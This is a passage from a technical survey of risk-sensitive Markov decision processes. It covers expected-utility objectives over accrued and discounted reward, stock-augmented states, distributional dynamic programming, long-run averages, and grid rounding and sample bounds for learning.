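| The set of available actions in each state is compact | The agent can choose any reward below 1, but not 1 itself. |
| Actions available in states arbitrarily close to s have a limit that is available in s | The agent can move to any point s from 0 to 1. A bonus of 1 + s is available everywhere except at s = 1. |
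| The reward can jump up at a point but not down (upper semicontinuity) | Action a, between 0 and 1, gives a reward of a, except that a = 1 gives nothing. |
| The distribution of the next state changes continuously with the state and action | Action a gives a reward of a and leads to a good state, except that a = 1 leads to a bad one. |

In the proof, Bäuerle and Rieder work backwards from the end of the run. They show that if the value function at one step has no downward jumps and is continuous and increasing in y, then some action attains the maximum at the step before, and the value function at that earlier step has the same properties. The argument then repeats. The compact action sets ensure that the maximum is attained, and the other conditions preserve the value function's properties from step to step. Because U is strictly increasing, it also has an inverse U⁻¹, which the certainty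 equivalent requires.

If there are finitely many states and actions, every condition except the one on U holds automatically. Bäuerle and Rieder also assume that every reward lies between two positive constants, which I write as r_min and r_max.

### Why discounting needs a third variable

With discounting, a reward r that arrives after t steps adds γ^t · r to the return. An agent that knows only s and y cannot tell how much its next reward will count. Bäuerle and Rieder therefore add a third variable, the accumulated discount z, which starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor γ at each step. If G is the discounted return from the current state onwards, the agent's utility will be U(y + zG), and the recursion is

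V(s, y, z) = max over a of E[V(s′, y + zr, γz)]

The run starts at y = 0 and z = 1. As in the undiscounted recursion, U is applied only at the end. A risk-neutral agent does not need z because E[y + zG] = y + z·E[G], so the policy with the largest E[G] is best for every y and every positive z.

The choice at B shows that z can change the best action even when s and y stay the same. Suppose the agent has the square-root utility and y = 2. With z = 1, the sure 4 has a utility of √6 ≈ 2.449 and the gamble has an expected utility of 2.439, so the agent takes the sure 4. With z = 0.5, the same rewards add only half as much to the return, so the stakes are smaller compared with what the agent already has. The sure 4 now has a utility of √4 = 2 and the gamble has an expected utility of 2.030, so the agent gambles.

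In a run of fixed length, the time step determines z, so a policy that uses s, y and the time step doesn't also need z. Tracking z is most useful when the run has no end, because the same rule for (s, y, z) can then be used at every step.

Discounting also increases the number of possible values of y. In the earlier case of ten rewards of 0 or 1, there were 11 possible totals. With γ = 0.9 the order of the rewards matters, and all 1,024 sequences give different totals. (If two gave the same total, 0.9 would be a root of a nonzero polynomial with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, whose only possible nonzero rational roots are 1 and −1.) After 20 steps there are more than a million totals, compared with 21 without discounting. With larger whole-number rewards, some totals can coincide, since a reward of 9 now counts the same as a reward of 10 one step later. But whole-number rewards generally no longer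 keep the table small, so a program has to round y to a grid and accept some error.

### Bounding the value of an endless run

The standard argument that value iteration converges in ordinary discounted problems is that the recursion multiplies the next state's value by γ, so each update shrinks any error by at least that factor. Bäuerle and Ott can use this argument for CVaR because γ factors out of the expected shortfall when the agent rescales the threshold.

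The recursion for a general U has no such factor. If V satisfies it, so does V + 5, so the equation alone does not determine the value. Bäuerle and Rieder solve this by bounding the value above and below with two sequences of estimates.

The lower estimate assumes that the agent plans for n steps and then receives nothing more. It starts from U(y), and each application of the recursion adds one more step of reward. Since rewards are positive, the estimate never falls.

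The upper estimate assumes that after n steps the agent receives r_max forever. It starts from U(y + z·r_max/(1 − γ)). Each application of the recursion replaces one assumed reward with a reward the agent can get, so the estimate never rises.

The true value always lies between the two. After n updates, the assumed and actual rewards still to come differ by at most γⁿ · z·r_max/(1 − γ). Multiplying this by the steepest slope that U can have over the relevant range gives a bound on the gap between the estimates:

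for concave U: γⁿ · z·r_max/(1 − γ) · U′(y + z·r_min)

for convex U: γⁿ · z·r_max/(1 − γ) · U′(y + z·r_max/(1 − γ))

A concave U is steepest at low totals, and after one step the total is at least y + z·r_min. A convex U is steepest at the highest total the agent could reach. Both bounds shrink to zero as n grows, so the two sequences converge to the true value. This also resolves the problem with V + 5, because the true value is the only solution, among functions with the continuity properties described above, that lies between the utility of receiving r_min forever and the utility of receiving r_max forever.

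Suppose that U(x) = √x, rewards lie between 1 and 2, γ = 0.9, and the agent starts with no accrued reward. The bound is then 10 · 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 0.01 after 66 updates. This error is small because possible utilities range from √10 ≈ 3.16 to √20 ≈ 4.47. The actual gap is even smaller, because the bound uses the square root's slope at a total of 1, which is 0.5, but after 66 steps the total is at least 9.99, where the slope is about 0.16. The bound requires r_min to be positive here because the slope of the square root is infinite at zero.

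These bounds cover only the error from stopping after n updates. They hold when the agent computes each update exactly for every y and z, and rounding y adds further error.

Bäuerle and Rieder also prove that applying a single rule f(s, y, z) at every step is optimal over an infinite horizon. The agent would seem to change its behaviour over time to someone who saw only s, because the rule also depends on y and z.

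Policy improvement is another way to find this rule. The agent starts with any rule f and computes its value V_f at every (s, y, z). It then looks for actions that would do better than f if it took them once and followed f afterwards, meaning those with E[V_f(s′, y + zr, γz)] > V_f(s, y, z). Switching to such actions gives a rule that is at least as good everywhere and strictly better wherever the agent switched. If no such action exists anywhere, f is optimal. In an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions, policy improvement finishes after finitely many rounds because there are only finitely many rules to try. This guarantee no longer holds with y and z in the state, and Bäuerle and Rieder prove only that the values converge to the optimum in the limit if the agent switches to the best action at every point in each round.

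### When fewer variables are enough

For some utility functions the agent can do without one of the extra variables. Take the power utility U(x) = x^p with p > 0. Dividing the total by z gives

E[(y + zG)^p] = z^p · E[(y/z + G)^p]

The factor z^p is positive and the same for every policy, so the best action depends only on s and the ratio y/z. The same holds for the logarithm, except that log z is an added term rather than a factor: E[log(y + zG)] = log z + E[log(y/z + G)].

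The ratio w = y/z is the agent's accrued reward in units of current reward, and later authors call it the stock. After a reward r, it becomes (w + r)/γ. For power utility, the recursion is

d(s, w) = γ^p · max over a of E[d(s′, (w + r)/γ)]

At B, the square-root agent switches from the sure 4 to the gamble when y/z rises past 2.25, whatever the value of z. This is why an agent with y = 2 gambled at z = 0.5, where y/z was 4, but not at z = 1, where y/z was 2.

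Exponential utility allows the agent to drop y but not z. With U(x) = −b^x, as before, the factor b^y comes out of the expectation, which leaves

h(s, z) = max over a of E[b^(zr) · h(s′, γz)]

The agent's aversion to risk is the same for every total, but discounting shrinks the rewards at stake as the run goes on. The agent therefore becomes less cautious over time, so it still needs z.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz illustrate this with an example from Jaquette. Every second step, the agent chooses between two gambles. The bold one gives a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the cautious one gives 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. The discount factor is ½ per step, so each choice counts a quarter as much as the one before, and the agent's utility is −e^(−x). The cautious gamble is better only when z is above about 0.456, so the agent should choose it once, at z = 1, and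 choose the bold one from then on.

| Plan | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|
| Cautious once, then bold | 1.64 |
| Always cautious | 1.53 |
| Always bold | 1.21 |

A risk-neutral agent would always be bold, since the bold gamble has a mean of 2 and the cautious one a mean of 1.4. Under the nested objective, it is optimal always to be cautious, so this objective may no longer agree with the certainty equivalent of the total under exponential utility once γ is below 1.

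Jaquette proved that in problems with finitely many states, an agent with exponential utility can always settle on one fixed rule after some number of steps. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner return to this property in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) and examine how stable the optimal policies are.

| Objective | What the agent tracks besides s |
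|---|---|
| Expected return | Nothing |
| Exponential utility | z |
| Power or logarithmic utility | y/z |
| CVaR with threshold k | (k − y)/z |
| Any other continuous, increasing U | y and z |

Bäuerle and Rieder describe the power case as similar in complexity to the exponential case. The number of variables is similar, but the number of values they take can differ greatly. In a run that starts at z = 1, z takes one value per time step, and the agent knows all of them in advance. The ratio y/z can take as many values as there are reward sequences. A table for power utility can therefore grow as fast as one indexed by y, while a table for exponential utility stays small.

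### A repeated betting game

Bäuerle and Rieder apply the theory to a gambler who plays a fixed number of independent games, with no discounting. The gambler wins each game with the same probability and gains or loses the amount bet. The reward from a game is the change in capital, so the gambler's current capital equals the starting capital plus y, the reward accrued so far. The state therefore needs no extra variable.

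Suppose the probability of winning is 0.6. With power utility, a gambler who bets a fraction f of the capital multiplies it by 1 + f or 1 − f. The current capital comes out as a factor, so the best fraction maximizes

0.6(1 + f)^p + 0.4(1 − f)^p

and depends neither on the capital nor on how many games remain. For p below 1, setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 + f)/(1 − f) = 1.5^(1/(1 − p))

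For the square root, p = ½, so the right-hand side is 2.25 and f = 1.25/3.25 ≈ 38.5%. Logarithmic utility corresponds to p = 0, which gives a right-hand side of 1.5 and a bet of 20%. As p approaches 1, f approaches 100%, which is what a risk-neutral gambler bets.

With exponential utility of base b, the best bet is a fixed amount, ln(1.5)/(−2 ln b), whatever the gambler's capital. For b = 0.9, it is about 1.92. Bäuerle and Rieder let this gambler borrow, because the best bet may exceed the capital. Without borrowing, the limit on future bets would affect the current one and complicate the solution.

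The table shows what these bets would mean for a gambler who starts with 100 and plays ten games.

| Utility | First bet | Capital after 6 wins and 4 losses | Expected capital after 10 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, b = 0.9 | 1.92 | 104 | 104 |
| Logarithmic | 20 | 122 | 148 |
| Square root | 38.5 | 101 | 210 |
| Linear | 100 | 0 | 619 |

After six wins in ten games, the average number, the square-root gambler has almost exactly the starting capital, even though the expected capital more than doubles. Runs with many wins account for most of that expectation, and the square root gives those runs more weight than the logarithm does. The linear gambler depends entirely on such runs and has a 0.6% chance of finishing with any money.

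A gambler with p above 1 seeks risk. Bäuerle and Rieder show that such a gambler bets everything whenever the probability of winning exceeds 1/2^p. With U(x) = x², this threshold is 25%, so a 30% chance of winning is enough.

### Long-run averages

An agent that runs forever without discounting cannot compare policies by their total reward if every total is infinite. It can instead take the certainty equivalent of the total over the first n steps, divide by n, and let n grow. Bäuerle and Rieder found that for every power utility with an exponent of at least 1, the lowest possible average cost equals the risk-neutral one, and a stationary policy that is optimal for a risk-neutral agent is also optimal under that utility.

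The result requires the process to be positive Harris recurrent under every stationary policy. Roughly, the process must keep returning to the same part of the state space, and the share of time it spends in each region must approach a value that does not depend on where it started. With finitely many states and actions, it is enough that under each stationary policy the process eventually enters a single set of states, wherever it starts, and keeps visiting all of them forever.

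Under this condition, the average cost over n steps approaches a constant with probability 1. With a power utility, dividing the certainty equivalent of the total cost by n gives the certainty equivalent of the average cost, so in the limit the agent is evaluating a constant and risk aversion has no effect. To show that no other policy does better, Bäuerle and Rieder use the fact that for a convex U, which makes the agent risk-averse about costs, the certainty equivalent of a random cost is at least its mean. With rewards, a risk-averse agent has a concave U and the certainty equivalent is at most the mean, so the same argument covers exponents between 0 and 1.

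Exponential utility behaves differently. For example, the total from n fair coin tosses that each pay 0 or 1 has mean n/2 and variance n/4. For the square root, −U″/U′ at the mean is 1/n, so the approximation used earlier gives a total risk penalty of about 1/8 for any n, and the penalty per toss approaches 0 as n grows. An exponential agent with b = 0.9 values every toss at 0.487 instead of 0.5, so its penalty per toss stays at about 0.013 for any n.

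The recurrence condition also matters. Suppose one coin toss at the start decides whether the agent will receive 0 or 2 at every step forever. The long-run average is then random. An agent with square-root utility values this gamble the same as a sure 0.5 per step, although the gamble's mean is 1 per step. The agent would therefore prefer a sure 0.9 per step, however long the run.

Bäuerle and Rieder left open the case of costs with an exponent below 1, where the agent seeks risk and the inequality for convex U no longer helps. Saucedo-Zul and Torres-Gomar (2021), in *A Cone Property in the Theory of Risk-Sensitive Average Criteria*, settle it for processes with finitely many states in which, under every stationary policy, each state can be reached from every other. They show that every positive exponent, and the logarithm, gives the risk-neutral average cost. Their proof relies on the fact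 that, under any policy, the average cost along almost every run is eventually no lower than the risk-neutral optimum, which is stronger than the corresponding fact about means. They also show that the sum of two utilities with this property has it too, so an agent with U(x) = x² + √x has the same optimal average.

In *A Characterization of the Optimal Certainty Equivalent of the Average Cost*, Cavazos-Cadena and Hernandez-Hernandez (2016) prove that for a nearly arbitrary U, the optimal average in finite processes of this kind equals that of some exponential utility, and the optimal stationary policies are the same. In the long run, a single number therefore describes the agent's risk attitude, and a stationary policy does not need y.

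### When the agent cannot observe its accrued reward

All of these results assume that the agent sees its state and knows how much it has collected. Bäuerle and Rieder (2015) drop this assumption in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*. Part of the state is hidden, and because costs may depend on the hidden part, the agent may not know its accrued cost either.

A risk-neutral agent in this situation replaces the hidden state with a probability distribution over it, which it updates after each observation. For a general U, the agent needs the observed part of the state, z, and a joint distribution over the hidden state and the accrued amount, because two separate distributions would not show how these are related. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be good or bad, and equally likely to have paid 0 or 10. These probabilities are the same whether good machines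 have paid 10 and bad ones 0, or the reverse. But a risk-averse agent values a further reward from a good machine more in the second case, because it has accrued nothing from that machine so far.

The earlier method also works with this larger state. The agent again applies U only at the end, and with discounting and an infinite horizon it can again use the same rule at every step. The conditions for an optimal policy are stricter because costs and transition probabilities must both vary continuously, but finite problems still meet them. If costs do not depend on the hidden part of the state, the agent can calculate its accrued cost exactly and needs a distribution only over the hidden part.

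## Which objectives accrued reward is enough for, 2022 to 2026

The theory of Bäuerle, Ott and Rieder covers expected utility, and it covers CVaR by turning it into a family of expected-utility problems. An agent might instead care about a quantile of its return, or misjudge probabilities as people do. If the objective depends only on the return distribution, some wealth-dependent policy can match any history-dependent one. But dynamic programming can find the best wealth-dependent policy for only a much smaller set of objectives.

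### Replacing a history-dependent policy

Suppose a policy π uses the full history and may also randomize. Different histories can reach state s at time t with the same accrued reward y, and π may choose an action with a different probability after each one. In s at time t with accrued reward y, the replacement for π chooses each action with the average of these probabilities, weighting each history by its probability under π.

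For example, suppose two fair coin tosses each pay 0 or 1, and the agent then reaches state B, where it chooses between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10. The policy π gambles after a 1 followed by a 0, but takes the sure 4 after a 0 followed by a 1. The accrued reward y is 1 in both cases, so the replacement policy gambles half the time when y = 1. Under both policies, runs that reach B with y = 1 end with a total reward of 5 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time and 11 a quarter of the time.

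The general proof shows by induction over time that the pair (s, y) has the same distribution under π and under the replacement at every time step. This holds at the start, before the agent has acted. Suppose it holds at time t. At each pair (s, y), the replacement chooses each action exactly as often as π does on average, so the triple (s, y, a) also has the same distribution under both. Because the process is Markov, the reward r and the next state s′ depend only on s and a. The pair at time t + 1, (s′, y + r), therefore has the same distribution under both. At the end of the run y is the return, so the two return distributions are identical.

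The earlier proof for expected utility gave a best policy that does not randomize. This proof covers any objective that depends on the return distribution, but the replacement policy may have to randomize. That policy also preserves the distribution of (s, y) only at each time separately, so the proof does not cover an agent whose objective depends on the lowest level its wealth reaches. Such an agent would also have to track the lowest level so far.

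*Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Shen and colleagues, 2022) uses this argument for objectives that are weighted averages of quantiles, which include CVaR. The result fails as written because the paper defines the replacement policy by averaging over histories with accrued reward of at most y. In the two-step example, where a coin flip gives a reward of 0 or 16 before the choice at B, the best policy for the square-root utility gambles only at y = 16. Averaging over "at most 16" would include the runs where the coin gave 0, so the replacement policy would gamble only half the time at y = 16, and the expected return would fall from 12.5 to 12.25. Averaging only over histories with accrued reward of exactly y fixes the proof.

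Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, state the result for every function of the return distribution. They focus on cumulative prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's model of how people judge risk. In this model, people compare outcomes with a reference point, give losses more weight than gains (2.25 times as much in a common version), and overestimate the probability of rare events.

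An agent that distorts probabilities may do best by randomizing. Suppose the sure reward at B is 6 instead of 4, and the agent has linear utility but treats a probability p of exceeding any given amount as √p. The sure 6 is worth 6, and the gamble is worth 10 · √0.5 ≈ 7.07. If the agent gambles with probability 8/13 and otherwise takes the 6, it gets at least 6 with probability 9/13 and gets 10 with probability 4/13. This is worth 6 · √(9/13) + 4 · √(4/13) ≈ 7.21, more than either choice alone.

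Dynamic programming fails here because the distortion applies to probabilities over the whole run. The value of an action at one state depends on what the agent would do, and how lucky it would be, in parts of the run it never reaches. Lepel and Barakat show that even exponential utility, which normally lets an agent ignore the accrued reward y, can require a wealth-dependent policy once the agent distorts probabilities.

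### What dynamic programming can do without accrued reward

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, ask which objectives dynamic programming can optimize exactly in every undiscounted, finite-horizon MDP if the agent tracks only the state and the time step. They use distributional dynamic programming, which stores the full distribution of future return at each state and time. Working backwards, the method picks the action whose distribution scores highest under the objective. If this fails, no method that stores less can succeed.

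Marthe and colleagues show that the objective must have two properties:

- **Independence.** Mixing the same third lottery into two options must not reverse their order. The agent needs this because it settles its choice in each possible next state without considering the others. CVaR lacks this property.
- **Translation.** Adding the same amount to every outcome of two options must not reverse their order. The agent needs this because it does not know y. The square-root utility lacks this property, as the choice at B shows.

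By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, a continuous objective with the independence property ranks return distributions by the expectation of some utility U. The translation property then narrows down U. Two utilities that rank all lotteries in the same way can differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant, so for every amount c there must be numbers A and B with

U(x + c) = A · U(x) + B for all x

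If U is differentiable, then U′(x + c) = A · U′(x), so increasing x by c multiplies the slope by the same factor for every starting x. Only constant and exponential slopes have this property, so U is linear or exponential.

The theorem covers objectives that are continuous in the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. It does not cover quantiles, which are not continuous in this sense, but the method cannot optimize them either because they lack the independence property. Storing whole distributions therefore adds no objectives to those Howard and Matheson could already optimize in 1972.

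Storing distributions is more useful for evaluating a fixed policy. Dynamic programming can compute the expected square of the return exactly if it also tracks the mean, although it cannot find the policy that maximizes this expectation. CVaR generally requires an approximation. Marthe and colleagues approximate each distribution by N equally likely values. If each reward lies in a range of width D and the utility has Lipschitz constant L, the error in expected utility is at most L · H² · D/(2N). In a test with N = 1000 and 70 fair coin tosses that each paid 0 or 1, the final Wasserstein error was about half the bound of 2.45.

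### Adding the stock

Adding accrued reward to the state does not contradict this theorem, because the enlarged process is a different MDP. Ávila Pires and colleagues use distributional dynamic programming on the enlarged state (s, w). The stock w is the ratio y/z from before, except that the designer can add a starting amount to y.

Changing the starting stock lets the same agent pursue different targets. Suppose each apple gives a reward of 1, there is no discounting, and the utility is −|x|, where x is the starting stock plus the return. The agent tries to collect exactly three apples if it starts with a stock of −3, and exactly two if it starts with −2.

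Let G be the discounted return from the current step onwards. The method compares actions by the distribution of w + G, which is the final total divided by z. This comparison gives the right answer only if the objective meets two conditions.

One condition is indifference to mixtures. If one option is at least as good as another from every possible pair (s, w), it must still be at least as good when the pair is random. Every expected utility meets this condition, but CVaR does not, which is why an agent that reapplied CVaR at B would abandon the plan that was best for the whole run.

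The other condition, indifference to γ, is that multiplying all outcomes by γ does not reverse the order of two options. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the agent's utility is 1 if the total exceeds 5 and 0 otherwise. The agent first waits one step for no reward, then chooses between a sure 6 and an even chance of 20 or nothing. Its stock is still 0, and 6 exceeds 5, so an agent following the method takes the sure 6. But the reward arrives one step late and adds only 3 to the discounted total, so the agent always misses its target. With the gamble, it would add 10 half the time and reach the target.

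An expected utility is indifferent to γ if there is a positive number α such that

U(γx) = αU(x) + (1 − α)U(0) for all x

Multiplying every outcome by γ then multiplies expected utility by α and adds a constant, so the order stays the same. For a power utility x^p on positive totals, α is γ^p, which fits the earlier finding that an agent with this utility needs only y/z. For exponential utility, no α satisfies the condition.

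Both conditions are necessary and sufficient when the horizon is finite. For any objective that violates one of them, Ávila Pires and colleagues construct an MDP where the method can choose a suboptimal policy even if it starts from the optimal return distribution. For an infinite horizon with discounting, their guarantee also requires the objective to be Lipschitz, meaning that the score changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in the return distribution.

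The table applies the conditions to their main examples. Where there is a target, the starting stock is minus the target.

| Utility of starting stock plus return | What the agent wants | α | Lipschitz | Where the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | High expected return | γ | Yes | Finite and endless runs |
| −\|x\| | A return close to the target | γ | Yes | Finite and endless runs |
| x below 0, otherwise 0 | A small shortfall from the target, or a high CVaR after a search over targets | γ | Yes | Finite and endless runs |
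| 1 above 0, otherwise 0 | A high chance of beating the target | 1 | No | Finite runs |
| −x² | A small squared distance from the target | γ² | No | Finite runs |
| 1 above a margin m > 0, otherwise 0 | A high chance of beating the target by m | None | No | Finite runs without discounting |

(The published lemma requires α to be below 1 whenever γ is. This is true of utilities that are continuous at 0, but the chance of beating a target has α = 1 and still meets the condition.)

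The last row depends on how the designer writes the problem. Beating a target by m is the same as beating a target that is m higher, so lowering the starting stock by m turns the objective into the chance of beating a target, which the method can handle with discounting.

For endless runs, the guarantee covers only a narrow class of utilities. A Lipschitz utility can satisfy the equation only with α = γ, because any other value would make its slope grow without limit either near zero or far from it. If the equation holds with α = γ for every discount factor, U must be a straight line on each side of zero. The starting stock determines which return corresponds to the bend. This class includes the utilities in the first three rows and the one that equals x above 0 and 0 below. Ávila Pires and colleagues use this last utility to maximize the average over the best outcomes, which suits a search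 for new algorithms, where poor results do no harm.

Within this class, the method's policy approaches the optimum quickly. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, L = 1 and an initial guess that all future returns are zero, the policy after n updates falls short of the optimum by at most 20 · 0.9ⁿ, which is below 0.01 after 73 updates. The stored distributions may never converge, because several can tie for the best score and the method may switch between them.

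### How a jump in utility can mislead the method

Ávila Pires and colleagues give a two-state example where the method fails without the Lipschitz condition. In one state, the agent can either wait and get a reward of 0, or collect a reward of 1 and move to the other state, where the run ends. The discount factor is below 1, the starting stock is 0, and the utility is 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise.

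Collecting immediately or after any finite number of steps n gives a utility of 1, because the return γⁿ is above zero, while waiting forever gives a utility of 0.

Suppose value iteration starts from the return of the policy that collects at once, which is already optimal. Waiting for one step and then following that policy also has a utility of 1, so the two actions tie and the method may select waiting. The same tie occurs at every update. If the method selects waiting each time, the stored return after n updates is γⁿ, which still has a utility of 1. But the resulting policy waits at every step, so it never collects anything and its utility is 0.

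A Lipschitz utility prevents this because the utilities of γⁿ and 0 can differ by at most Lγⁿ, so the stored value must approach the value of waiting forever as n grows. (Ávila Pires and colleagues describe the tie as if it held at any stock. It holds at a stock of 0, which is all the example needs. With γ = 0.9 and a stock of −0.95, collecting at once beats the target, but waiting a step raises the amount still needed to about 1.06, more than the agent can ever collect.)

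It is not known whether a continuous utility can cause the same failure. The analysis of −x² shows only that value estimates can converge at very different speeds for different stocks. In an MDP where every reward is zero, an initial guess that the future return is 1 shrinks to γⁿ after n updates. The error in utility at stock w is then γⁿ · |2w + γⁿ|, so after any number of updates, the error is still large at large enough stocks.

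### An objective outside expected utility

For an expected utility that meets the conditions, an agent does not need to store distributions. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that ordinary dynamic programming on (s, w) can maximize it with the reward

αU(w′) − U(w) + (1 − α)U(0)

where w′ is the next stock and α serves as the discount factor. When the agent adds up these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the utility of the final total minus the utility of the starting stock.

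Without discounting, the reward is U(y + r) − U(y), the utility gained by adding r to the accrued reward y. Because this reward depends on y, it can reproduce the square-root utility at B, which no reward based only on the original state and action could do.

Some objectives need the distributions. One example scores 1 if the starting stock plus the return is certain not to be negative, and 0 otherwise. No expected utility ranks returns this way. The objective gives an even chance of 1 or −1 the same score as a sure −1, which is 0, but any expected utility that ranks 1 above −1 also ranks the even chance above a sure −1.

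The objective is nevertheless indifferent to mixtures, because a run is certain to avoid a negative total only if this is certain from every pair (s, w) it might reach. Distributional dynamic programming can therefore optimize it over a finite horizon. In the two-step example with a starting stock of −4, the agent must take the sure 4 if the coin gives 0, and can choose either option if the coin gives 16.

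If the starting stock is −5, the agent cannot be certain of avoiding a negative total when the coin gives 0, so every policy scores 0 at the start of the run, however likely it is to end above zero. A small chance of a loss scores the same as a sure loss, so the objective is useful only when a loss can be ruled out.

Ávila Pires and colleagues also prove that any objective that is Lipschitz and indifferent to mixtures is an expected utility. Their guarantee for endless runs therefore covers only expected utilities, although they leave open whether the Lipschitz condition is necessary.

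### Why tracking the discount admits more utilities

Bäuerle and Rieder's 2014 theory allows any continuous, strictly increasing utility with discounting, including exponential utility, which is not indifferent to γ. The two results are consistent because Bäuerle and Rieder's agent tracks y and z separately. It compares actions by E[U(y + zG)], where y + zG is the final total in first-step units, so it never has to rescale outcomes.

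In the example with a target of 5, that agent takes the sure 6 if z = 1 and the gamble if z = 0.5. The stock is 0 in both cases, so an agent that tracks only s and the stock must act the same way in both.

Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why the older theory does not require indifference to γ. Their own theorem confirms this for finite horizons. If z is part of the state and each reward is zr instead of r, the problem has no further discounting. The stock is then the starting amount plus y, and every objective is indifferent to a discount factor of 1. Distributional dynamic programming can therefore optimize any expected utility, though it must track an extra variable.

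For endless runs, each theory covers cases the other does not. Bäuerle and Rieder can handle the square root and the exponential, but they assume that utility always increases and that rewards are positive. Ávila Pires and colleagues allow rewards of either sign and utilities such as −|x|, which falls once the agent passes its target.

### Objectives that depend on where the agent has been

Ávila Pires and colleagues also allow several kinds of reward, each with its own stock, so an agent can meet several constraints or keep several quantities near their targets. The objectives in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* require a running total for every state-action pair, because they depend on how often a run visits each pair.

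One of its examples is a robot that tries to divide its time evenly among three rooms in a row. If the robot is in the middle room and has visited only one of the end rooms, it should usually go to the other. Its accrued reward does not help it choose, since the task may involve no reward.

The robot can instead add γ^t to the total for the pair it visits at time t. These totals determine the final visit frequencies, so they are a sufficient summary, but they may not compress the history. With γ = 0.9, no two histories give the same totals, for the same reason that different sequences of 0 and 1 rewards gave different discounted sums earlier. Without discounting, the totals are visit counts, which compress the history more. With four pairs that can follow each other in any order, ten steps allow about a million sequences but only 286 sets of counts.

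A designer could encode the counts in a single number by giving a reward of 1 for visiting one pair, 100 for another, 10,000 for a third and so on. Accrued reward would then be a sufficient summary, but it would take as many values as the counts do, so the table would be no smaller.

Because a full table would be so large, *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* uses Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating runs from the agent's current situation. In one test, the agent explored a 10 × 10 grid where it could get stuck on difficult terrain, and exploring more evenly lowered its cost. Over 128 runs, a nearly risk-neutral agent had an average cost of 0.167 and a worst cost of 0.93. A strongly risk-averse agent avoided the difficult terrain, which raised its average cost to 0.30 but cut its worst cost to 0.48.

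The agent needs these totals because the objective applies to each run separately. If it applied to visit frequencies averaged over many runs, a state-only policy would be enough. By the replacement argument, averaging a policy's action probabilities over all histories that share s and t preserves how often the agent takes each action in each state at each time, and so preserves the average frequencies. But a robot that tosses a coin to pick one of two rooms and stays there for the whole run visits both equally often on average, even though it never explores both in a single run.

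## How much data learning needs, 2022 to 2026

The methods described so far assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities. When an agent has to learn them, adding the accrued reward y to its state increases computation at least in proportion to the number of levels of y, because the agent must compute a plan for every level. The amount of data needed for a good plan hardly grows, because y has no effect on which state comes next.

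### Rounding accrued reward to a grid

If rewards can take any value, a program has to restrict the accrued reward y to a finite set of levels. One way is to round each reward up to the next multiple of a width η and keep a running total ŷ of the rounded rewards. The agent uses dynamic programming on (s, ŷ) to find the plan that maximizes E[U(ŷ)], then follows it while collecting the true rewards.

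If U is increasing with Lipschitz constant L, rounding lowers the agent's expected utility by at most LHη. Rounding up adds less than η to each reward, so at the end of the run ŷ exceeds the true total by at most Hη, and U(ŷ) exceeds the true utility by at most LHη. The chosen plan has the highest expected U(ŷ) of all plans, including the plan that is best under the true rewards. Because rounding up never lowers a total, the best plan's expected U(ŷ) is at least its true expected utility, and so the chosen plan's expected U(ŷ) is too. The chosen plan's true expected utility is at most LHη below its expected U(ŷ), so it is also at most LHη below the best plan's true expected utility.

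With H = 20, L = 1, rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.5, the width of each level must be 0.5/20 = 0.025. Totals range from 0 to 20, so the agent needs about 800 levels. For a tolerance of ε, the number of levels is about LH²/ε, so doubling the length of a run quadruples the number of levels.

The loss can come close to this bound. Suppose a risk-neutral agent with the same grid chooses between a path that gives a reward of 0.0001 at each of 20 steps and a path that gives a single reward of 0.475. Rounding raises the first total from 0.002 to 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged, so the agent takes the first path and receives 0.473 less than it would have on the second.

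Bastani and colleagues prove a similar result for weighted averages of quantiles, a class that includes the expected return. Their theorem puts the loss at η for a run of any length, which the example contradicts, since η there is only 0.025. The proof in their appendix rounds the rewards one step at a time, allows a loss of η for each step and arrives at Hη, which is correct. (L does not appear because these objectives are already in units of reward.)

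The square root has no Lipschitz constant on totals that start at zero, because its slope there is infinite. But adding d to a total never raises its square root by more than √d, so the loss is at most √(Hη), and a finer grid can still bring the agent as close to the optimum as it likes. To keep the loss below 0.1 over 20 steps, the agent needs about 40,000 levels, compared with 4,000 for a utility with L = 1. If the agent starts with a total of 1, the slope never exceeds 0.5 and 2,000 levels are enough.

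If U is discontinuous, no grid spacing η is fine enough for every problem. Suppose the agent needs a total of at least 1 and chooses between a sure reward just below 1 and an even chance of 1 or nothing. If the sure reward rounds up to 1, the agent takes it and always misses the target. However small η is, some reward below 1 rounds up to 1.

### Why one estimate serves every level

Suppose the agent in the two-step example does not know the odds of the gamble at B. Each time it gambles, it learns something about those odds, which are the same whether it has accrued 0 or 16. The same is true in any MDP, because the next state and the reward depend only on s and a, and y changes only by adding the reward. An agent that sees a move from s to s′ with reward r therefore knows that the same draw would have taken it from (s, y) to (s′, y + r) for any y.

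The effect on the amount of data is easiest to calculate when the learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. Suppose there are S states, A actions and M levels of y, the learner knows the rewards, U lies between 0 and 1, and the transition probabilities do not change over time. The learner draws n samples for each state-action pair, uses the observed frequencies as the transition probabilities, and runs the recursion on (s, y).

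For one action in one state, at one time and one level of y, the true value is the average of V_{t+1}(s′, y + r) over next states, where V_{t+1} is the true optimal value function. If the learner had V_{t+1}, it could estimate this average from its n samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, the estimate would be off by more than e with probability at most 2·exp(−2ne²).

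There are SAHM such averages. The probability that at least one estimate is off by more than e is therefore at most 2SAHM·exp(−2ne²). Setting this equal to δ gives

n = (1/2e²) · ln(2SAHM/δ)

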